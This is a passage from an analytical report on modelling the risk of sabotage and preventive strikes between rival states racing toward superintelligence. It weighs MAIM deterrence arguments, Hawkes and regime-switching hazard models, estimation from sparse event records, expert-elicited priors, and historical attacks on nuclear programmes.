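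A simple condition shows what the proposal requires. Suppose a leader that keeps to a moderate pace can expect a payoff of p₀. If it races, it gets 1 unless its rival strikes, which happens with probability P and leaves it with s. The threat deters racing if

P > (1 − p₀) / (1 − s).

If p₀ is 0.5 and a strike would leave the leader with nothing, the chance of a strike must be above 50% to deter the leader. If the leader would have a payoff of 0.4 after a strike, the chance must be above 83%. If the payoff would be 0.5 or more, even a certain strike wouldn't deter the leader.

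The most serious objection from MIRI concerns s, which determines how much of a project a strike removes. The essay argues that sabotage would delay a project without preventing it, and that delay is too small a penalty when the prize might be world dominance. Its author reports never having seen sabotage halt AI development in a tabletop exercise, though there have been few such exercises. If s is too high, rivals would have to threaten punishment beyond the AI project itself, which would raise the risk of escalation.

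Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that MAIM only needs to delay dangerous development for some years, until states can agree on something more stable. Even a leader that refuses to stop would have to divert resources to defence. This is a reasonable argument that delay is valuable, but it lowers the standard from deterring a race to slowing one. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also predicts that deterrence would slow progress without halting it permanently.

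**What restraint is worth.** Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection by Iskander Rehman and his co-authors at RAND that a state that stops would be essentially as badly off as one that is attacked, because it loses its programme either way. That would make p₀ equal to s in the condition above, so P would have to exceed 100%. The objection is strongest if only one side stops. *Against racing to AGI* notes that mutual deterrence slows both sides, which makes restraint worth more than defeat. The dispute about p₀ is therefore partly about whether the leader can be sure that its rival has also slowed.

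**Whether the rival can respond in time.** P depends on how quickly a rival notices a bid for dominance and acts, and on how long the bid takes. If the rival responds at a rate δ and the bid takes T months, then

P = 1 − e^(−δT).

At an illustrative rate of 20% a month, P is 91% for a bid that takes a year but only 10% for one that takes two weeks. T has to be at least 3.5 months for P to reach the 50% threshold, and about nine months for P to reach 83%.

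Hendrycks and Khoja propose treating an "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research, as a red line. They say most projections put the time from there to superintelligence at months to years, but they also report David Abecassis's counterargument that it could take days or weeks. MIRI prefers an earlier red line, such as advanced chip production or the concentration of computing power. An earlier line would lengthen T and make violations easier to see, but it would also delay some of AI's benefits. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that countries could lengthen T by cutting back their AI infrastructure, and raise δ by allowing each other some monitoring.

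A rival may not be able to recognise a violation. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, while a country can approach superintelligence in steps too small to justify an attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* is also about poor visibility. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a vague line can still deter. American generals have indicated that they might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and no rival seems keen to test which attacks would qualify.

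In a hazard model, a vague red line appears as a smooth rise in the strike rate rather than a jump. It can deter a large advance, but a leader who advances in small steps faces only a small extra hazard at each step.

False alarms add to the hazard directly and also weaken deterrence. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, warns of a hair-trigger standoff in which each side watches the other almost to the point of paranoia. Suppose a strike leaves the leader with nothing, and a leader that keeps to a moderate pace still has a 30% chance of being struck by mistake. Restraint is then worth only 0.35 instead of 0.5, so the chance of a strike has to exceed 65% to deter racing. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that misjudged attacks are a danger, but they attribute it to the superintelligence race and argue that inspections and agreed escalation ladders would reduce it.

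What an attacker stands to lose, K, includes harm from the victim's response. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear policy review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM works by disabling a project in advance, so it needs neither retaliation nor proof of who was responsible. A project can indeed fail no matter who attacked it, but fear of the victim's retaliation still raises K, so this reply does not fully answer Wildeford and Delaney.

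K may also rise over time. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if better security makes covert sabotage impossible, only the threat of open attack will remain, and the standoff will become dangerously unstable.

The hazard depends partly on how much the rival would lose by waiting. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that superintelligence would necessarily bring world domination, because progress may be gradual and a rival may be able to steal the leading models or keep its nuclear forces safe. Mazarr likewise expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and unevenly across fields. If either view is right, the rival loses less by waiting, so the hazard is lower. Hendrycks and Khoja, however, think that automated research could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. These writers disagree about the expected shift in power in the commitment-problem condition, and evidence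 on how much AI speeds up AI research would help to settle the question.

**Whether to defend the laboratories.** Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while dispersing and protecting their own. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against hardening that a rival could see as a drastic escalation, because the threat works only if projects remain vulnerable. If the leader would race anyway, Mazarr's approach reduces the damage and gives rivals less reason to strike. If the threat restrains the leader, protection can make a strike more likely. Suppose the chance of a strike on a racing leader is 70%, and hardening raises s from 0 to 0.4. Before hardening, the leader holds back because 70% is above the threshold of 50%. Hardening raises the threshold to 83%, so the leader races. Unless hardening also makes the rival much less willing to attack,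 the chance of a strike rises from almost nothing to 70%.

A modeller who fitted a hazard to the quiet years before the hardening would have estimated a rate near zero. Those years would look the same in the record whether the threat had worked or had never existed.

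## Estimate the parameters from recorded events

A record with few disruptions is hard to interpret, and even one with many may not be enough to choose between models, because several can fit it about equally well. The table lists the main parameters and the data that could help estimate each one.

| Model | Parameter | Unit | Data that could inform it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Hazard from outside causes, λ₀ | Events per month | Disputes and cyberattacks between rivals before AI mattered |
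| Capability | State hazard, h(c) | Events per month | Disruptions matched to capability scores |
| Capability | Step hazard, k(c) | Events per unit of capability | The same, from periods with different speeds |
| Capability | Exponent on speed, ζ | None | The same, from at least three speeds |
| Perceived lead | Ceiling | Events per month | Attacks by states that thought they were far behind |
| Perceived lead | Midpoint and scale | Months of lead | Attacks matched to officials' estimates of the lead |
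| Hawkes | Background rate, μ | Events per month | Attacks with no earlier provocation |
| Hawkes | Branching ratio, n | None | A long record with exact dates, including small events |
| Hawkes | Average delay, τ | Months | The same, with evidence of which attack answered which |
| Regime-switching | Hazards in calm and in crisis | Events per month | Events, plus independent evidence of tension |
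| Regime-switching | Entry and exit rates | Switches per month | Start and end dates of many crises |
| Race | Each side's speed | Stages per month | Capability scores and computing power |
| Race | How often leaders consider attacking, ρ | Times per month | Archives and intelligence |
| Race | Cost of an attack, K | Share of the prize | Past decisions to attack or hold back |
| Race | Speed that an attack removes, f | Share of speed | Recovery times after past attacks |

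### The likelihood of a record

The standard method, maximum likelihood, chooses the parameter values that make the recorded events most probable. For k events at times t₁ to t_k in a record of length T, the quantity to maximise is

log L = Σ log λ(tᵢ) − ∫₀ᵀ λ(t) dt.

The sum comes from the events. The chance of an event in a short interval around tᵢ is proportional to λ(tᵢ), so the sum is larger if the model has a high rate when disruptions happened. The integral is the cumulative hazard H, and it comes from the gaps between events, since the chance of nothing happening in them is e^(−H). A model with a high rate everywhere has a low likelihood because it predicts events in months that had none. For a constant rate, log L is k log λ − λT, which is largest when λ = k/T.

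Suppose the capability index c rises steadily from 0 to 1 over 60 months, and disruptions happen in months 12, 30, 41, 48, 53 and 58. The best-fitting constant rate is 10% a month, with a log L of −19.8. The best-fitting exponential hazard rises about ninefold, from 2.7% a month to 25%, with a log L of −18.7. In both fits, the hazard integrates to 6 over the 60 months, which equals the number of events.

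The exponential model has one more parameter, so it would fit at least as well even if capability had no effect. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) corrects for this by, in effect, subtracting 1 from log L for each parameter. The exponential's log L is 1.1 higher, so it leads by only 0.1 after the correction. The 95% interval for its growth over the takeoff runs from a halving of the hazard to a 300-fold rise. Six events that seem to come faster as capability grows are therefore very weak evidence about how steeply the hazard rises.

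The same formula works for a Hawkes process, because λ(tᵢ) depends only on events before tᵢ. But Filimonov and Sornette (2013), in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*, warn that the Hawkes log-likelihood can have several peaks. A numerical search can stop at a peak that isn't the highest, so the modeller should run the search from many starting values.

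### Adding capability and the lead

Medical statisticians face a similar problem when they relate a patient's repeated test results to the risk of death. Their joint models estimate the path of the test results and the hazard together. Miranda-Afonso and Rizopoulos (2026), in *Extended Joint Models for Longitudinal and Time-to-Event Data*, describe versions in which the hazard depends on a measurement's current value, its current slope or both. With a term for the perceived lead, z, the equivalent for disruptions is

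log λ(t) = log λ₀ + a₁ · c(t) + a₂ · v(t) + a₃ · z(t).

Each additional month of lead multiplies the hazard by e^(a₃). The effects multiply here but add in h(c) + k(c) · v. Either formula can go into the likelihood.

The choice of inputs to a hazard model can change the conclusion. Oppong, Rizopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Functional forms in joint models for longitudinal and time-to-event data*, related white blood cell counts to survival in 680 brain cancer patients. Using the current count, they estimated that each extra unit raised the hazard of death by about 1.1%, with an interval that included zero. Some other forms, which used features such as the slope or past exposure, led to different conclusions from the same data.

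They also describe a lagged form for effects that take time to appear. If a government needs six months to prepare an attack, the hazard should depend on capability six months earlier, c(t − 6).

Joint models also allow for measurement error in capability scores. Using noisy scores directly in the hazard usually makes the effect of capability look too small, so these models estimate the underlying smooth path of capability and use that instead. This is appropriate if the hazard depends on true capability, but not if it depends on how a rival reacts to the published scores.

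A Hawkes model can include capability in its background rate. *Bayesian Analysis of Covariate-Driven Hawkes Processes with Application in Plant Epidemiology* (2026), for example, combines outside variables with self-excitation. Testing whether an outside variable matters is harder. According to *Hawkes process with a diffusion-driven baseline* (2025), the only theoretically sound test is complex and computationally demanding.

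### Fitting hidden regimes

If we knew when each crisis began and ended, a regime-switching model would be easy to fit. The hazard in crisis would be the number of disruptions during crises divided by the months spent in crisis. The entry rate would be the number of crises that began divided by the months of calm.

When the regimes are hidden, the modeller can use the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, as *Modelling and understanding count processes through a Markov-modulated non-homogeneous Poisson process framework* (2020) does for insurance claims. The modeller starts with a guess at the parameters and uses it, with the whole record, to calculate the probability of crisis at each moment. The algorithm then re-estimates the parameters using those probabilities as weights. A month with a 70% chance of crisis counts as 0.7 months of crisis and 0.3 of calm, and the algorithm divides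 that month's disruptions in a similar way. It repeats the two calculations until the parameters stop changing.

The precision of the estimated entry and exit rates depends on the number of crises, which is smaller than the number of months in the record and may be smaller than the number of disruptions. From a record with 30 disruptions in three crises, we can learn a fair amount about the hazard during a crisis but little about how often crises begin.

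### What a few events can show

If events occur independently, the variance of their count equals the mean. A rate estimated from k events therefore has a relative error of about √k/k, or 1/√k. This error is 32% with ten events and 10% with a hundred.

If no events occur in T years, the estimated rate is zero, but the true rate, λ, may be higher. The chance of recording no events is e^(−λT), which falls to 5% when λT is about 3, so the 95% upper bound on λ is about 3/T a year. The table applies these results to a ten-year record, assuming a constant rate.

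| Events in ten years | Relative error | 95% range for the yearly rate | Chance of at least one in the next 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | Below 0.30 | Below 45% |
| 1 | 100% | 0.003 to 0.56 | 0.5% to 67% |
| 4 | 50% | 0.11 to 1.02 | 20% to 87% |
| 10 | 32% | 0.48 to 1.84 | 62% to 97% |

So ten years without a disruption are compatible with an almost 50% chance of a disruption in the next 24 months, even if AI doesn't change the rate. Showing that the rate is below the 0.5% a month used in earlier examples would take 50 years without a disruption.

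Clustering makes the estimates less precise, because ten events that triggered each other carry less information than ten independent ones. With a branching ratio of 0.5, the relative error over a long record doubles, so ten events give a relative error of 63%.

In *A new method for augmenting short time series*, Utkarsh, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied how many events are needed to tell a Hawkes process from a Poisson process. They simulated Hawkes records of various lengths with a branching ratio of 0.5 and compared the two models using the AIC. For short records, the AIC often wrongly selected the Poisson model. The length needed depends on the parameters, so the result is not a minimum for all Hawkes processes.

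In another test, they simulated ten records from each process, with 30 events per record and a branching ratio of 0.57 for the Hawkes process. Single records were generally inconclusive, but combining the ten records of each type (300 events) identified the right process with more than 95% confidence. A list of a dozen disruptions is therefore very unlikely to show whether one triggers another. If the AIC favours the Poisson model on such a list, that may be only because it penalises the Hawkes model's extra parameters.

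The delay between events is also difficult to estimate. In an example with six events and a true branching ratio of 0.9, Utkarsh and colleagues found that kernels with very different initial heights and decay speeds fitted almost equally well, provided the area under the kernel stayed the same. This uncertainty is serious because the delay largely determines how far attacks escalate during a takeoff once the branching ratio exceeds 1.

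They then applied the method to pain reports from 39 patients with sickle cell disease. When they analysed each patient's record separately, 28 records favoured the Poisson model, but 36 favoured the Hawkes model once they combined each record with similar ones. The estimated effect of one report on the next faded within minutes, even though patients were asked to report daily, so some of the apparent excitation may come from patients making several entries in one sitting. A list of disruptions would have the same problem if it counted every strike in a campaign separately.

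### Why steady growth hides the effect of speed

More events do not always help. An identification problem arises when different parameter values predict the same record, however long it is.

Suppose a raw measure of capability, X, grows at a steady rate g, so that dX/dt = gX. If the hazard has a state part hX and a step part k · dX/dt, then

λ = hX + kgX = (h + kg)X.

We can estimate h + kg from the record, but not h and k separately. If growth is 10% a month and the fitted hazard is 0.6% × X, a pure state hazard with h = 0.6% and a pure step hazard with k = 6% fit the data equally well. If growth then doubles to 20% a month, the predicted hazard at each level of X stays the same under the state model but doubles under the step model.

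Taking the logarithm of X does not solve the problem, because the logarithm rises in a straight line. Its growth is therefore constant, and the step hazard cannot be distinguished from part of the background rate. Oppong and colleagues likewise note that a patient's slope is most informative when the test results follow a curve. Their study also had hundreds of patients on different paths, whereas frontier AI has only one history.

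Only changes in speed, such as the rise in the growth of Epoch AI's index from 6 to 14 points a year, can separate the two effects. Over equal periods at each speed, half of the provoked events would fall in the faster period under a flat state hazard, and 70% would under a linear step hazard. If the step hazard were correct, about 37 provoked events would be needed for an 80% chance of rejecting the even split at the 5% level. This calculation ignores the other changes in US-China relations over the same years.

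The lead is easier to separate from capability because China's measured lag has both grown and shrunk while capability kept rising. But it is hard to know what officials believed about the lead.

### When a rising rate looks like self-excitation

If AI progress gradually raises the background rate, a Hawkes model with a constant background may wrongly attribute the rise to self-excitation. It would then underestimate how much capability raises the chance of a first disruption.

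Researchers in finance have far more data, and they have still argued over this problem for more than a decade. In *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets* (2012), Filimonov and Sornette used the branching ratio to measure what share of price changes in S&P 500 futures came from earlier price changes rather than from news. Their estimates rose from about 0.25 in 1998 to 0.65 in 2010. In *Critical reflexivity in financial markets* (2013), Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud argued that the ratio had been close to 1 throughout.

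Filimonov and Sornette answered with simulated data in which no event triggered another. For each real trading day, they generated independent events, averaging the number of price changes recorded that day, and then joined the days into two-month records. The true branching ratio was 0, but the fitted ratio stayed near 1. In another simulation, the true ratio was 0.5 throughout, but a 40% difference in the background rate between the two halves of the record raised the estimate to 0.9. Standard checks of the fit did not detect the error.

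Hardiman and Bouchaud (2014), in *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process*, proposed a simpler estimate from the mean and variance of the number of events in a fixed window:

n ≈ 1 − √(mean / variance).

As the window grew, their estimate for the futures approached 1. They added that this conclusion holds only if markets are Hawkes processes. That condition matters because the formula treats all extra variance as self-excitation. Suppose independent disruptions average two a year in quiet years and six in busy years, and the two kinds of year are equally common. The yearly counts have a mean of 4 and a variance of 8, so the formula gives a branching ratio of 0.29 when the true value is 0.

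Omi, Hirata and Aihara (2017) measured the effect on real data in *Hawkes process model with a time-dependent background rate*. They fitted Hawkes models to 122 trading days of Japanese stock index futures, with about 2,000 events a day, and varied how freely the background rate could change over time.

| Background rate | Average branching ratio |
|---|---|
| Constant within each day | 0.81 |
| Straight lines between points about two hours apart | 0.66 |
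| Straight lines between points about 30 minutes apart | 0.45 |
| Flexible curve | 0.41 |

The flexible curve fitted best, even after a penalty for its complexity. In *The endo–exo problem in high frequency financial price fluctuations and rejecting criticality*, Wheatley, Wehrli and Sornette (2019) also let the data determine how flexible the background should be. They strongly rejected a branching ratio of 1 for the markets they studied.

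A background curve that is too flexible causes the opposite error. If it follows every burst of events, it leaves nothing for self-excitation to explain, and the estimate of n falls towards 0. Omi and colleagues had enough events to avoid both errors. With a few dozen disruptions, the modeller has to restrict the background in advance, for example by letting it depend only on c, and then report how the estimate of n changes under other restrictions.

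Cyberattack data show a similar pattern. *Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series* (Gurjar and Camp, 2026) analysed 251 million intrusion detection alerts from a university network. In a 1% sample, a Hawkes process fitted better than Poisson models with constant or varying rates. In the full data, excitation was weaker and the alerts looked more like a Poisson process with a smoothly changing rate. Excitation was strongest when alerts were grouped into intervals of one or two minutes, and it weakened quickly as the intervals lengthened to 15 minutes.

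Some of this fading is unavoidable, because an interval longer than the delay between events hides their order. But the result shows that clustering over minutes need not extend to longer periods. One automated scan can set off many alerts, a very different process from a government deciding to retaliate. The branching ratio for sabotage over weeks or months should therefore not be estimated from alert data.

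### When disruptions change capability

Capability may affect the chance of a disruption, and disruptions also slow capability growth. If the capability index normally rises by 14 points a year and a disruption delays progress by three months, growth that year falls to 10.5 points. An analyst who compares yearly growth with yearly disruptions will find more disruptions in slow years and may conclude that fast progress is safer, even if fast progress caused the disruptions.

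The remedy is to let the hazard at each moment depend only on what happened earlier, and to add a second equation for how much each disruption slows growth. Fitting a smooth curve through the whole record of scores breaks this rule, because scores from after a disruption pull down the curve before it. Miranda-Afonso and Rizopoulos describe a useful method for such cases, which is to stop updating the measurement at a chosen event. For example, the hazard after an organ transplant can depend on the old organ's condition only up to the operation.

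Careful timing does not remove every form of reverse causation. Fear of sabotage can slow a leader before any attack occurs, so the record may contain few months of fast progress under a serious threat. International tension can also raise both AI spending and the number of attacks. If a model has no measure of tension, its estimate of the effect of capability would then include some of the effect of tension.

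### Secret, late and roughly dated events

A record of sabotage contains only the attacks that somebody discovered and disclosed. If the record includes a share p of attacks and the true rate is λ, the recorded rate is pλ, and modellers cannot separate p from λ using the record alone. A rise in p from 20% to 60% would triple the recorded rate, just as a tripling of attacks would. They need outside evidence about p, such as declassified files that show how many past operations went unnoticed.

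Missing events also make self-excitation look weaker than it is. If the true branching ratio is 0.5 but only a random quarter of attacks become known, Hardiman and Bouchaud's formula gives an estimate of 0.24. Attacks from before the record began have a similar effect, because the events they triggered have no recorded cause. Utkarsh and colleagues allow for this by letting the rate start above or below its background level and return to it gradually.

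Late discovery makes recent attacks look rarer than they were. If sabotage takes a year on average to be discovered, with exponentially distributed delays, only 37% of the attacks in the final year will be known when the record ends. For a hazard without self-excitation, the modeller can correct for this by multiplying λ(t) in both terms of the likelihood by the probability that an attack at time t would be known by the end of the record.

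*A Mixed Self-Exciting Process to Model Epileptic Seizures* (Kanaster, Silva and colleagues, 2026) deals with both gaps and rough dates in the seizure diaries of 407 people. Participants recorded only daily totals and, on average, kept the diary on 43% of days. The model repeatedly filled in possible seizure times within recorded days and in unrecorded periods, so its estimates reflect the uncertainty about those times. It assumes that whether people kept the diary had nothing to do with their seizures. Secret sabotage violates the equivalent assumption, because attackers try hardest to hide the most important operations.

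Knowing only the month of each event has little effect on the estimates if the hazard depends on capability or the lead, which change slowly. Each month's count then follows a Poisson distribution whose mean is the hazard integrated over that month. But in a Hawkes process, the order and spacing of events within the month also matter, and the likelihood of the monthly counts has no usable formula.

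*Neural Networks for Parameter Estimation of the Discretely Observed Hawkes Process* (Lambe, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares ways around this. Some methods that reconstruct the missing times are quick but biased, while a simulation method that approximates the true likelihood is accurate but slow. The paper's own method makes a rough estimate by filling in the times, then corrects it with a neural network trained on simulated records with known parameters. It was about as accurate as the best slow method, and the paper applies it to weekly counts of measles in Tokyo and salmonella in New South Wales. The method can correct for lost dates, but it still needs enough events to estimate from.

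Filling in missing event times carelessly can make independent events look self-exciting. Filimonov and Sornette simulated independent events at an average of seven a second, grouped them by second, and then spread each group over a tiny fraction of that second. The fitted branching ratio was 0.86, when the true value was 0. An analyst who dates every disruption to the first of the month would make the same mistake. Spreading the events across the whole month avoids this but hides any real retaliation that came within days.

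### Pooling types of event

Sabotage, supply cut-offs and military clashes may each be too rare to analyse alone. Treating them as one type gives more events but assumes they all have the same rate. Partial pooling estimates a separate rate for each type but pulls the estimates towards a shared average, most strongly for types with little data.

Kanaster and colleagues do this for people with epilepsy by giving each person a multiplier drawn from a gamma distribution with a mean of 1. For a simple rate without self-excitation, the estimated multiplier for a type of disruption would be

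(φ + observed events) / (φ + expected events),

where the expected number comes from the shared rate, and a larger φ means that the types differ less. Suppose φ is 2 and the shared rate predicts four events of each type. A type with no events gets a multiplier of 0.33 instead of 0, and one with eight gets 1.67 instead of 2.

Ignoring such differences causes another kind of false self-excitation. Kanaster and colleagues show that a model without the multipliers underestimates the background rate and overestimates excitation, because it treats some people's frequent seizures as chain reactions. The same could happen if a modeller pooled the records of a rival that attacks often with those of one that rarely does.

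Partial pooling can't solve the problem of steady growth, because every type of disruption shares the same history of AI progress. It also needs a value for φ, which is hard to estimate from only three or four types, so the modeller may have to rely on expert judgement.

### Surprise model releases as natural experiments

A modeller could use a surprise release to separate AI's effect from slower political trends. If an unexpectedly capable model appears on a date unrelated to international tension, the modeller can compare hostile acts shortly before and after the release.

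Suppose hostile cyber operations normally happen twice a month, and a surprise release raises their rate by half for three months. We would expect six operations in the three months before a release and nine in the three months after. With only one release, the 95% interval for the ratio of the rate after to the rate before would run from about 0.5 to 4, which is too wide to show whether the rate rose. Ten such releases would give 60 operations before and 90 after, and the interval would narrow to about 1.1 to 2.1.

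Finding ten would be difficult. New records on Epoch AI's index sometimes come less than two months apart, so the periods would overlap. A rival with good intelligence may also react before the public release, and a new model can change how many attacks victims discover. The analyst should therefore date attacks by when they began, where possible, and check whether detection changed at the same time.

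The rate of hostile acts after a release could also help to separate state hazards from step hazards. If the new level of capability is itself dangerous, the rate should stay high until something else changes. If the advance alone provokes the rival, the rate should jump and then fall back. Retaliation can also cause a temporary burst, so this test works best with operations whose attacker and motive are clear.

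## Set parameters when there are too few events

A modeller with few or no recorded disruptions still has to give every parameter a value. In Bayesian statistics, the modeller states these guesses explicitly as a prior, which is a probability distribution over the values a parameter might take, and then updates it with the events and event-free months in the record.

### A prior for each parameter

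A gamma distribution is a convenient prior for a hazard rate because the update takes one line of arithmetic, the same one that pooled different types of disruption. Suppose judgement suggests a hazard that adds up to H over some period, and k events then happen. The modeller multiplies the whole hazard by

(φ + k) / (φ + H),

where φ expresses confidence in the original judgement. With φ at 1, the 90% range for the true rate runs from a twentieth of the guess to three times it. With φ at 4, it runs from a third to about double.

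At the illustrative rate of 0.5% a month for 24 months, H is 0.12. With φ set to 1, the estimate falls only to 0.45% a month if no disruption occurs, because two years without one were already likely under the prior. A single disruption raises the estimate to 0.89%.

Months without a disruption at low capability provide even less evidence about how steeply the hazard rises. Suppose the hazard is 2% a year at c = 0 and grows as e^(βc), and the modeller thinks β is equally likely to be 0, 2.4 or 4.8. At c = 1 these values imply 0.02, 0.22 and 2.4 disruptions a year. If c rises from 0 to 0.3 over two years without a disruption, each value still has a probability of about a third. A disruption at the end of those two years would change the probabilities to 14%, 29% and 57%. Until a disruption occurs, the prior for β largely determines the forecast for the late takeoff, so the modeller should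 report results for several priors.

| Parameter | Possible values | Suitable prior | Question that helps to set it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard at c = 0 | Above 0 | Gamma | How likely is a disruption in a year at today's capability? |
| Growth with capability, β | Any | Normal | How likely would it be in a year at c = 1? |
| Branching ratio, n | 0 or more | Gamma | How many further attacks would one attack directly provoke? |
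| Average delay, τ | Above 0 | Lognormal | How long would a government take to respond? |
| Midpoint of the lead curve | Above 0 | Lognormal | At what lead would leaders be as likely to attack as not? |
| Exit rate from crisis | Above 0 | Gamma | How long would a crisis last? |
| Speed that an attack removes, f | 0 to 1 | Beta | How much would research slow after an attack? |

The choice of prior distribution can accidentally exclude an outcome. For example, a beta prior for the branching ratio n keeps n below 1, which rules out attacks that escalate without limit, regardless of later data.

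### Turning expert answers into parameters

Most experts find it easier to give a probability than a rate or an exponent, so the modeller asks for probabilities and converts them. Suppose experts put the chance of a disruption at 2% a year if capability stays at c = 0 and at 20% a year if it stays at c = 1. A constant hazard λ gives a yearly probability p of 1 − e^(−λ), so

λ = −ln(1 − p).

The hazards are therefore 0.020 and 0.223 a year. If the hazard is exponential in c, the natural logarithm of their ratio gives β = 2.40. Using the probabilities in place of the hazards would give 2.30, and this error grows as the probabilities rise. Over a 24-month takeoff in which c rises linearly, the experts' curve gives a 15.5% chance of at least one disruption.

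An exponential fits two answers exactly, so checking whether it is the right shape requires a third. This curve implies a 6.5% chance a year at c = 0.5. An expert who says 15% instead probably has in mind a hazard that rises early and then levels off.

The questions should be conditional on capability because experts also disagree about how fast AI will improve. Suppose two experts both accept the curve above, but one expects c to reach 1 in 24 months and the other expects it to reach only 0.25. If asked for the chance of a disruption in the next 24 months, the first would say 15.5% and the second 5.4%. This difference looks like a disagreement about rivals, but it comes entirely from their forecasts of AI progress.

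A question also has to describe c = 1 in words, such as "AI beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks", and ask the expert to imagine capability staying there for a year. If capability rose during the year, the answer would include some step hazard. Asking again with rising capability can then show how much the expert thinks speed adds to the hazard.

When experts disagree, the modeller can run the model with each expert's curve and average the resulting probabilities, as with any uncertain hazard path. Keeping the curves separate also lets the modeller give more weight to the experts whose curves better fit later events.

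### Delaney's 25%

Oscar Delaney, writing for the AI policy think tank IAPS, published one of the few probability estimates for sabotage between AI rivals. He multiplies three probabilities. He gives a 70% chance that China expects near-total disempowerment if the United States develops superintelligence alone. If so, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks delay American AI by at least six months. If both happen, he gives a 60% chance that the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. The product is about 25%, which he describes as the chance that these dynamics slow AI by six months or more.

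Delaney gives no time window, so this figure is not a hazard rate. A probability of 25% corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.29, but the monthly rate depends on the number of months it covers.

| Assumed window | Monthly rate if the probability is 25% | Monthly rate if it is 42% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| 5 years | 0.48% | 0.91% |
| 10 years | 0.24% | 0.45% |

The 42% is the better figure for a model of disruptions. Delaney counts the second step as true only if attacks cause a six-month delay, so the chance of such a delay by his estimates is 70% × 60%, or 42%. The third step, that the United States then backs down, matters for whether deterrence works, but the disruption has already happened by then. The 42% also leaves out attacks by countries other than China. Delaney notes that Russia may have more reason than China to attack, since it cannot otherwise compete in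 AI.

His assumption that the steps are "largely independent" is also questionable. He defines each credence as conditional on the earlier steps, and if they are, he can multiply them without assuming independence. But it is hard to treat the earlier steps as settled when judging the next one, so people may give their overall credence instead. If 70%, 60% and 60% were overall credences, the chance of all three steps could be anywhere from 0 to 60%.

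A shared cause could easily raise the chance of all three steps above 25%. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI will look decisive to both governments. If it does, each step has a 90% chance. If it doesn't, the chances are 50%, 30% and 30%. The overall credences are still 70%, 60% and 60%, but the chance of all three is 39%.

Other links could lower it. Delaney says that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate. He adds that if the United States expects an attack and expects to back down afterwards, it may choose not to race visibly. The threat would then slow AI without an attack, and a hazard model that counts only attacks would leave out that slowdown.

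It would be more useful to ask, "If an American project fully automates AI research and stays at that level for a year, what is the chance that Chinese attacks during that year delay it by at least six months?" The answer would convert directly into a hazard at one value of c. A separate question could cover delays that the United States accepts to avoid an attack.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

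Past attacks on nuclear programmes are another source of priors. They are probably the closest analogue to a preventive attack on an AI project, because the attackers also wanted to stop a rival from gaining a decisive technology.

*Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* (Fuhrmann) counts more than a dozen times since 1941 that a state attacked nuclear facilities in a country without nuclear weapons. Most of these attacks came during ongoing wars, including the Allied raids on a heavy water plant in occupied Norway and the strikes between Iran and Iraq in the 1980s. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) counts only two peacetime strikes, Israel's raids on Iraq in 1981 and on Syria in 2007.

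Two peacetime strikes in 71 years is a worldwide rate of 2.8% a year, or at least 17% if wartime attacks are included. To get the risk to one programme, the modeller has to divide by the number of hostile pairs of states in which one had a programme under way. If there were ten such pairs in an average year (an invented number), the peacetime rate would be about 0.3% a year for each pair.

Cases in which leaders considered an attack and held back are at least as useful. They help to estimate P(K < L), the chance in the perceived-lead hazard that a serious review ends in an attack. Fuhrmann describes at least eight peacetime reviews that did not lead to one. India considered striking Pakistan three times, and Indira Gandhi approved one plan before calling it off at the last minute. Egypt, Pakistan and the Soviet Union also considered strikes, as did the United States, against China in the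 1960s and North Korea in 1994.

With the two raids, that makes ten reviews, two of which ended in an attack. A uniform prior gives a mean estimate of 25% for P(K < L), with a 95% range from 6% to 52%. The true figure may be lower, because some reviews that ended in restraint are probably still secret.

A history of violent conflict between two states was close to a necessary condition for one to attack the other's nuclear programme, and states were more likely to target the programmes of authoritarian states than those of democracies. The size of these effects is very uncertain. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) estimates a coefficient of 2.845 for violent conflict, with a standard error of 1.006. If this coefficient were used as an exponent in a hazard model, violent conflict could multiply the rate of attack by anything from about 2 to 120.

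The evidence on whether costs deter attackers is less consistent. An earlier version, *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2009), found that neither the prospect of retaliation nor international condemnation deterred attackers who felt threatened enough. Yet Fuhrmann's case histories suggest that military costs helped stop American strikes on China and North Korea, and that India feared condemnation. The race models rely heavily on the attacker's cost, K, so a modeller should give its effect a wide prior.

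Iran provides a test of these findings. In 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps judged an attack less likely than media coverage implied, partly because neither Israel nor the United States had fought an overt war with Iran. Israel and Iran then exchanged missile strikes in 2024, which shows that a predictor's value can change during the period of a forecast. The United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 (The Soufan Center, 2025). This doesn't refute the 2012 judgement, which gave no probability or end date and relied partly on the predictor's earlier value. Horschig, in *Replication Data for: Turning a Blind Eye*, finds an overall rising trend in preventive attacks on nuclear programmes from 1942 to 2023, so a constant rate may also be wrong.

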